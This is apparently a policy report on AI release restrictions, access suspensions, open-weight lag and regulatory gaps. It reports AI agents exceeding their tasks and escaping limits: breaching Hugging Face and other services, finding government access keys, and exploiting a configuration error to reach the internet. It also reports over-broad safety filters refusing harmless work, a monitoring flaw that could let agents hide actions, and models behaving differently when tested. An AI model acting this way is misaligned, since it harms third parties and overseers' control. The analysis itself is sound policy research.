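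Users lost the models overnight. The National Security Agency was testing Mythos at the time, and a legal startup sued the government, claiming that losing Fable did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (Tech Brew). Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A manager at the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders worldwide had become wary of relying on models that can disappear from the market (*Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). Researchers can measure part of the loss using data on what programmers did while the models were unavailable.

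Some of the loss continued after the models came back. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and Fable 5 already had a wider safety margin than any earlier model. The June filter flags even more harmless requests during routine coding. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but from a less capable model. These losses can still add up. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments, sometimes because it misclassified science questions as hacking or biology risks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later loosened the biology filter, which suggests that the first setting blocked more than necessary.

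### Officials and critics on the suspension

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited national security. When he lifted the controls, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). He also wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd verb, given that the executive order signed ten days before the suspension disclaims any power to license models.

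The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this was licensing in disguise. The government had no public standard for what makes a model too dangerous, published no reasoning, and gave Anthropic no way to appeal, so the company had to negotiate in private. Cato dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines as a model for AI, but considers it better than this process because the agency answers to Congress and has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks.

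Cato also claims that companies that refuse the government's voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic says it had worked with officials on testing before the release. If officials wanted to punish the company, its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude is a likelier motive, as Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* suggests. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a punishment, an honest mistake or a sensible precaution.

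The complaint about procedure is much stronger, and Anthropic largely shares it. The company wants any power to block a release to come from a statute that sets out a fair process based on technical facts. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Part of the rating would depend on how much more a method lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. Before suspending Fable 5, an official using this scale would have had to compare it with the next-best model.

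### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, after weeks of talks. OpenAI had already planned to release the model in stages. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick then called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and advised him not to start even a staged release until other agencies had signed off.

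On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview for a small group, and Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days later. The government's request could have caused less than 13 days of delay, because OpenAI had planned a staged release anyway, or more if the talks held up the preview.

OpenAI complied under protest, saying that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders and should not become the default. Axios's source said officials were responding to the model's abilities and were not trying to control the industry. No law forced OpenAI to agree, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. But OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse, because a rival had just lost its best product for two weeks.

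The government has not published anything it learned from the delay, so the benefit is unknown. The loss was probably larger than it would have been a month earlier, because Fable 5 was also unavailable for the first five days. During those days, programmers who wanted the strongest model had to use an older one from either company. A rule that delays several developers at once leaves everyone with a weaker alternative, so estimating the loss from each delay separately and adding them up would understate the total.

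### The agent incidents and the rules that might have applied

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of that model, also took part in the July breach of Hugging Face. The government had been deciding which customers could use Sol, but the breach came from a test inside OpenAI. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and Perez notes that OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. The agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

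OpenAI probably had to report the breach in the European Union, but state officials say it did not have to in California. Exposed records alone do not trigger California's reporting requirement, so the state's law probably would not have required a report of the June access to an Australian government health portal either.

Reporting rules have a larger gap before an incident occurs. OpenAI noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment, and OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have accidentally encouraged this. SB 53 would probably not count this behaviour as an incident, and a company could probably leave it out of its quarterly summaries of internal risk.

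A limit on tools at release would not have prevented the breach. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly write that regulators concentrate on the terms of release and pay too little attention to how companies run and contain their models. The relevant tool limit would have been a ban on internet access for agents under test, but OpenAI believed its test environment was already isolated. A legal requirement would therefore have helped only if someone had tried to break the isolation before the test began.

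In other cases the agents had permission to be online. OpenAI's agents went beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site (The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*). A read-only permission tier would not have kept them from finding the keys, but it could have stopped them from logging in with them.

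Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to do so. If this holds up, a shutdown power like the one California officials propose would do little about agents unless developers also build the means to stop them. A system that someone stops in time often causes no harm and never enters the record, so the 80% should not count as a failure rate.

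### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can defeat sophisticated defences without instructions. OpenAI said it had set up isolated test environments and was monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, according to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

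The precautions slowed research before they affected customers. Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It then paused *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

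OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Other users could have the rest of the model, so the restriction mainly affected security professionals outside the test group. The release came less than a month after the August warning, but outsiders cannot know how long the delay was, because that depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

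This case shows that a developer can sell a model while withholding its most dangerous functions. It is less reassuring that the developer also sets its own safety standard. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework during the same weeks, as SB 53 allows (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

### OpenAI's pause on tool use

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The work that resumed was internal, so customers probably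 noticed little. OpenAI lost 11 days of research with its best models, and those models now train without internet access, which may limit what they can learn.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before restarting training. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

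People outside the company also benefited. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without realising that it affected security, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

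The purpose of the delay is clearer in this case than in any of the others. OpenAI learned more about its defences from 11 days of deliberate attacks on them than it would have from 11 days without any. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI chose the tests and decided when it had passed them.

On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relies on in production, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

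## Natural experiments: what was lost when access to AI was cut

Governments have twice cut people off from an AI model they were already using for work. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. These events are natural experiments because the users did not choose when to lose the model.

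A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, since other things change in the same weeks. Suppose developers who lose a model finish 90% of their tasks on time before the cut and 84% during it. Developers who keep the same model go from 91% to 87%, perhaps because of a holiday. The first group fell by six percentage points but would probably have fallen by four anyway, so losing the model accounts for about two of those points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that without the cut both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the two groups' rates rose and fell together when neither had lost a model.

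### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) applied this method to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Developers there propose changes to a project as *pull requests*, which someone with permission then merges or rejects. Anthropic's coding agent can label a contribution with the name of the model that helped write it. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

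Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8 when they lost Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving software problems, Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Claude-labelled contributions naming Fable 5 | All contributions merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | – | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
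| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The last column covers everything these developers submitted, labelled or not. Hua's main estimate uses only the labelled contributions and subtracts the changes in the comparison group. By that estimate, access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The data are therefore consistent with no effect, a slight harm or a gain of up to about four points.

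Hua also compared the two weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, since nobody had the model in either period. The difference should have been roughly zero, but it was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That is compatible with zero but larger than the effect she was looking for, so the design probably can't detect a difference of one or two points.

Developers with access to Fable 5 did not use it for everything, which pulls the estimate toward zero. Adjusting for this gives a gain of 2.7 points for each contribution that used the model (−2.6 to +8.0). Some work labelled "Fable 5" may also have come from the weaker Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's safety filters passed some requests to that model. In one benchmark this happened in a fifth of runs.

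Fable 5's 26.9% share in July is weak evidence that users hardly missed it. Subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. A third of the July contributions also carried a Claude label that named no model, mostly because one developer used a custom label. Excluding these contributions, Fable 5's share is about 41%.

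### What a merge leaves out

The share of contributions that were merged had little room to rise, since it was above 90% before Fable 5 came out. It is also a weak measure of quality. In a sample of 2,019 contributions, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median contribution was merged within half an hour. A merge in this sample mostly means that a developer was satisfied with their own code. If Fable 5 saved them an hour of corrections before merging, the merge rate would not show it.

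The number of contributions is more informative, because it has no ceiling. The 297 developers and a few others on Hua's list submitted an average of 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. They did not visibly slow down when they lost access to the model. But Hua has no good comparison group for this figure, so a general rise in activity could have hidden a small loss.

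The sample is also unusual, because it includes only public code and only about 1% of merged contributions made with Anthropic's agent have the model's name in the place Hua searched. During the suspension, just 84 of the 253 active developers opened anything with a Claude label. When Hua used all of the developers' contributions and gave each developer equal weight, the gain was 3.6 points and narrowly reached statistical significance. None of her many other alternative calculations for the suspension did, which is about what chance would produce. Still, typical developers may have lost more than the prolific ones who dominate the main result.

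Three days is a short time to get used to a model. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. If she is right, much of the benefit of a stronger model comes later, once people trust it with harder tasks, and three days of access cannot reveal it.

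### Being one version behind

Despite these weaknesses, the suspension put users in nearly the same position as a release rule would, because they lost the best model but kept the next-best one. Opus 4.8 scored considerably lower on tests than Fable 5, though it had come out only twelve days earlier.

Hua's second analysis measures something closer to the effect of a sixty-day review. Anthropic released new Opus models six to ten weeks apart in 2026, so a sixty-day wait would leave users roughly one version behind. Across five upgrades, four of Opus and one of Sonnet, Hua compared 1,208 developers' contributions in the week before each release with those in the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of contributions merged within seven days changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), and contributions failed automated checks about as often as before.

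The developers chose to upgrade, so this is weaker evidence than a suspension imposed from outside. Developers who upgrade quickly may be better at using new tools, but that should have exaggerated any benefit, and Hua found none.

Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more contributions a week than those who did not switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Hua's findings do not really conflict with those of Merali's trial, although she presents them as different. The 8% a year that Merali found is only about 1.4% over two months, which is well within Hua's interval.

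The same width means the data cannot rule out a large loss from delay. If the benefits of AI double every year, the earlier delay formula gives a loss of 11% of those benefits for a two-month delay. Hua's upper limit is a gain of about 10% in all merged work, so a loss of about that size remains possible. The result makes a large loss from a short delay less likely for everyday programming, but it is not evidence about work that only the newest model can do.

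### Italy without ChatGPT

Italian users lost much more in 2023, because OpenAI withdrew the whole service. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, wrote that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, but that figure refers to software releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. Their total activity did not fall measurably, and releases soon recovered.

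A larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that draft. It compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the first four working days of the ban and found no overall effect on output. Less experienced Italian users were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code without their noticing. More experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

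*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all four weeks of Italy's ban. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4%. Among the quarter with the newest accounts it fell by 15.2%, while more experienced developers showed no reliable change. Overall output returned to normal after the ban, but the beginners had not fully recovered four weeks later.

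Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every contribution. Kreitmeir and Raschky also classed half of all users as less experienced. The longer period studied by Bonabi and colleagues cannot explain the whole disagreement, because they found a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. Their 6.4% is the better estimate of a month's loss because it covers the month, but the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

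The studies also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's chatbot Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, which completed code as people typed, remained available, but it seems to have been a poor substitute for ChatGPT. The loss was similar in programming languages Copilot fully supported and in those it did not.

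Many Italians got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The measured losses therefore understate the losses that a ban nobody could evade would have caused. Many companies forbid such software on work computers, so the ban probably affected businesses that complied more than individuals determined to evade it. People could evade a restriction on a dangerous model in the same way if it relied on blocking users by country.

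ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began, and far weaker than current models. Developers would presumably lose much more than 6.4% if they lost all AI today, but a release rule would not remove their access to all AI.

### Financial analysts and share prices

The ban also affected analysts, who write reports rather than code. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Because news about a company reaches both groups, the comparison removes its effect. The Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts.

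In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also found that the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell Italian shares widened, especially for companies that few analysts follow. A wider gap usually means traders are less sure what a share is worth, so the loss of a writing tool may have affected people who never used it.

Their working paper also estimates that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI did around 9% worse than others during the ban. Four weeks of lost productivity cannot account for a gap that large, so the 9% does not measure what a month's delay costs. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules to come, or the estimate may include something unrelated to ChatGPT.

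### Losing a tool and getting it late

People who lose a tool have to rearrange work they had built around it, unlike people waiting for a new one. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to give up language models for four working days. They postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their writing. Some also felt they understood their work better. The study had no comparison group, and participants knew the models would soon be back, which made it easy to put tasks off.

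Some of these losses come from the interruption itself. A planned delay would avoid them, so the Italian figures probably overstate the loss from delaying a release for the same length of time. In *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Bertomeu criticises the Italian authority for consulting nobody whom the ban affected. A published review period would at least give businesses notice, so they could plan.

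### Where extra output gets stuck

A better model adds little finished work if another step is already the slowest. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week with an old model and 120 with a new one, but its reviewers can check only 90. The team finishes 90 with either model, so a late release doesn't reduce its finished work. If the reviewers can check 110, the team finishes ten fewer changes for each week of delay, compared with twenty fewer if review had no limit.

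*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pressure grew at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 contributions. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged contributions within a year. Output barely changed after the announcement, rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and approached double only in the tenth month.

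By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many contributions. Automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved work without comment. Developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often than before, so the strain on reviewers had not yet led to visibly worse code.

Most of the gain came from practice. Developers doubled their earlier output only after roughly nine months of using AI. The company's staff adopted new models some time after each release, and a business that needs months to adopt a model may hardly notice if it arrives a few weeks late. However, He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three leading models released during the study, and the company's records do not show which model each developer used. The share of contributions labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release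 of Claude Opus 4.5, so a better model may also have mattered.

In the delay formula, a bottleneck acts like slower growth in benefits, so each month of delay loses less. Patching security flaws was also a bottleneck, because Mythos Preview found them faster than people could fix them. But AI can also ease a bottleneck, as automated review did at this company. Withholding a model that is much better at reviewing code or writing patches would keep the bottleneck in place, and could lose more of the benefits than the formula suggests.

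### Late launches in the European Union

Europeans have also had to wait for products already available elsewhere. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to 13 July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky place the first launch of both in the weeks before Italy's ban, which implies delays of about four months for Bard and fourteen for Claude. Both delays are much longer than the two months that the House bill's review could take. Europeans had ChatGPT for nearly all of that time, so they missed only what Bard or Claude could do that ChatGPT could not.

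These dates do not show that regulation caused the wait. A company may launch late because it is unsure how privacy law applies, or because it has not yet translated the product, set up payments and support, or found enough computing power for another large market. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after both launches, so it did not yet bind either company. The General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law behind Italy's ban, is a more likely legal cause.

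Comparing neighbouring countries that share a language but not a legal system could help separate these explanations. If a French-language product reached Switzerland months before France, translation could not explain the gap, and differences in law would become a more plausible cause. Researchers could then compare developers in the two countries before and after the French launch, as the Italian studies did with the ban. They would need a large sample, because the effect of gaining a second chatbot is probably smaller than the 6.4% that Italian developers lost when they lost access to their first.

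## What reporting and access rules fail to cover

Italians could get around the 2023 ban on ChatGPT by hiding their location. Reporting and access rules have larger gaps. They apply only to developers a government can reach, most of their requirements start when a model is released, and they depend on tests that may be wrong or soon out of date.

### How long a restriction can hold

A restriction on a closed model loses most of its effect once anyone can download an equally capable one. Whoever downloads an open-weight model also runs the software around it, so the developer can't limit the model's tools or switch it off. The *open-weight lag* is the time the best open-weight models take to reach a capability level after the best closed models reach it.

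Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, and measured four months for the first five months of 2026. The lag seems to be longer for hacking, the ability behind most of this year's restrictions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four to seven months, and the newest estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is six to seven.

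| Measured by | Published | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that open-weight models are falling further behind. AISI's earlier tests, on models from January to September 2025, found a lag of six to ten months, which suggests the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by July.

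A sixty-day review is much shorter than any of these lags, but a restriction with no end date, like the one on GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions, can outlast them. After six or seven months, an attacker could probably download a model that does the same things, after which the restriction would prevent very little. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, that period ended in early November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

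The lag is measured from the closed model's release, so a rule that delayed every closed model by two months would shrink a six-month lag to four, even if the open-weight model arrived on the same day as before. But some open-weight developers may rely on *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, withholding the stronger model would slow them too, and the restriction would remain effective for longer than the lag suggests.

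AISI proposes that defenders with access to the best closed models use the lag to prepare. Vetted access gives them that time, but they also have to get their fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. Shipping fixes faster would help against such attacks whichever model the attacker used.

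Any check on open-weight models has to come before release, because a later recall cannot reach copies people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not cover these models so far. Restricting them would also deprive defenders of useful tools. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

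### Whether restrictions help China

An American rule might drive customers to developers it does not cover. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, and its developer's shares rose as much as 48% (Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026)). Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, as saying the US policy encouraged companies worldwide to use cheaper Chinese models. Lawfare reports that a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and that even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to gain independence.

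This evidence shows what sellers and investors expected, but not how many customers left. The shares might also have risen anyway, because GLM-5.2 was a strong model. Most of the developers in Hua's study switched to an older Claude model, though her data would probably have missed many who moved to another company.

Much of the criticism concerns how the government acted. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls American policy volatile and argues that this undercuts safety efforts worldwide. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, asks for a more coherent and transparent policy. If unpredictability is what drives customers away, a published rule with a fixed deadline would do less damage than an overnight suspension, even with a longer wait. A separate problem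 was that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality. Vetted access depends less on nationality, and Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) makes a broader case against country-based controls.

Restrictions would last longer if the US and China coordinated their rules. *How the US and China can step back from the battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that both governments should use their talks on AI to end the escalating contest. China may have its own reasons to cooperate. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (FDD, 2026) reports that in July China was considering export controls on its models, partly because of their growing hacking ability. If China kept its strongest models at home, attackers elsewhere would have only weaker ones.

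In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control agreements and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Under such an agreement, each side would need a way to check the other, which is hard when the most capable models may never leave the laboratory.

A sixty-day review gives rivals little time to catch up. Chinese laboratories are also short of computing power and capital, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains. But the twelve-month delay that Gan's model permits is longer than any lag in the table. If Chinese developers' best models are about as far behind as the open-weight ones, a rival could overtake before the delay ended.

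### Research inside the companies

A release rule also does little to limit what a developer does with a model before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the main frontier AI laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | What begins only at outside release | What covers internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Public transparency report | Safety framework, quarterly summaries, incident reports |
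| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed report on the model | General safety framework, serious incident reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | The ban on deploying without taking part in testing | Duty to hand over code, data and weights on request |

Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The quarterly summaries leave out the underlying test data, and the states have no independent way to verify them. Under the Senate bill, officials could ask for a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know the model existed.

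European law is less clear. The Act treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal models that have tools and do real work. If they are right, the gap is narrower in Europe than in the United States, though a developer could still argue that a particular model was only for research.

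A rule meant to slow an AI company by delaying its releases need not slow its research. Suppose the company finishes a stronger model every four months and the rule delays each release by two months. The company's researchers use each model from the first day and start training the next one at once. After a year the company has still finished three models, and if each has made its research 10% faster, it has kept all of that gain. Customers, academics and smaller competitors have received every model two months late.

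Internal use of AI matters more as AI does more of the research. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it has reached the first goal. Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones, and may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

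Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does work the company relies on, reaches sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the activity. The reduced-safeguards trigger might have applied to OpenAI's test before anything went wrong. But regulators would have to rely on the company to tell them when a trigger had been met. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run an unreported model would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

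Internal models also change too often for occasional reports to keep up. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March it could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. Inspectors could track these changes better with continuous logs than with quarterly summaries, and the United States already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Such access would make trade secrets more likely to leak, so the inspectors would need secure facilities as well as expertise.

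Kwon and Casper also mention blocking a company's releases until its internal practices comply. This looks like the most practical penalty, because release is the only time the company needs something from the outside world. The penalty would be weak against a company that earned more by using a model privately than by selling it.

### What users can add after the report

A capability report describes what a model can do with the software and computing power its testers gave it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways people can later get more capability from the same model.

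A model often does better with more computing power, which lets it work longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a larger gain. GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, but attackers can also retry failed tasks.

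Google's Big Sleep adds tools such as a code browser and a debugger to a language model. Goemans and colleagues credit it as the first AI agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in software. Adding software in this way costs far less than building a new model, and others can copy the design once someone publishes it.

Users can make a model more capable by adding data or equipment. A government might connect it to classified information about software flaws, or a laboratory might add unpublished data on a pathogen. In some research, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Few people hold such data or equipment, but the developer's testers cannot measure what the model would do with it.

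Tool limits can prevent harms that a report on the model misses. Suppose testers find that a model cannot break into a company's network. After its release, a customer gives the model a debugger and a hundred attempts, and it can now break in. The report is out of date, but a rule that the agent may contact only approved addresses still blocks the attack, because it restricts the agent's actions however capable the model is. A cap on computing per task could also limit what users gain from repeated attempts.

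A limit on tool access works only if the customer cannot remove it. Many business customers run their own control programs and use the developer's model only to generate text. The developer can refuse a request, but it does not control what the customer's program does with an answer. Some limits therefore have to be enforced elsewhere, for example by the bank that makes a payment or the company that manufactures DNA to order. The US government's AI Action Plan already requires federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

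Cloud companies could also watch for unusual bursts of computing combined with signs of dangerous content. Goemans and colleagues doubt this is practical yet because of privacy law, the expense, and the difficulty of telling an attack from a large legitimate job.

Reports can also be improved. The European Code of Practice calls for developers to update their reports after a material change in capability, such as one caused by new tools or more computing power during use, but each developer judges what is material. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers estimate what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, and keep retesting after release as new techniques appear. A report could then state, for example, what a team with $10,000 and a month could do with the model.

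One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, since most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing the model remains necessary, but they reply that more people can do dangerous things as cheap additions improve, even if the best performance still requires the newest model. This seems right for attacks on poorly defended systems, where last year's level of capability may be enough.

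### When the tests are wrong

A test can understate or overstate a model's risk even on the day it is run. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and one that does might hide an ability or behave unusually well. It might also attempt an attack it would refuse in real use, because it treats the target as part of an exercise.

Flawed benchmarks can make a model look too weak if the marking rejects correct answers, or too strong if the answers were in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public tests could therefore mean a true lag of nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some testers run open-weight models through outside providers whose versions may perform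 worse.

Tests with tasks that are too short miss differences between strong models. Suppose the longest task in a test takes an expert eight hours, and two models complete almost everything. One might be able to work unaided for a week while the other fails after a day, but their scores would be the same, because the test measures only the minimum each model can do.

Short tasks can also make a model look better than it is. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four months on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but by almost seven months on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Its simulated networks also lack active defenders, so success there overstates what a model could do against a well-protected company.

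A capability report based on a small sample of tasks can understate what a model can do. Kimi K3 achieved none of the most severe exploits in its 41 tasks, but if those tasks were a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. At that rate, someone who tried twenty different flaws would have about a three in four chance of at least one success. A report based only on the 41 tasks would also have missed that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in AISI's simulated network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times (Woodward and Rogoyski).

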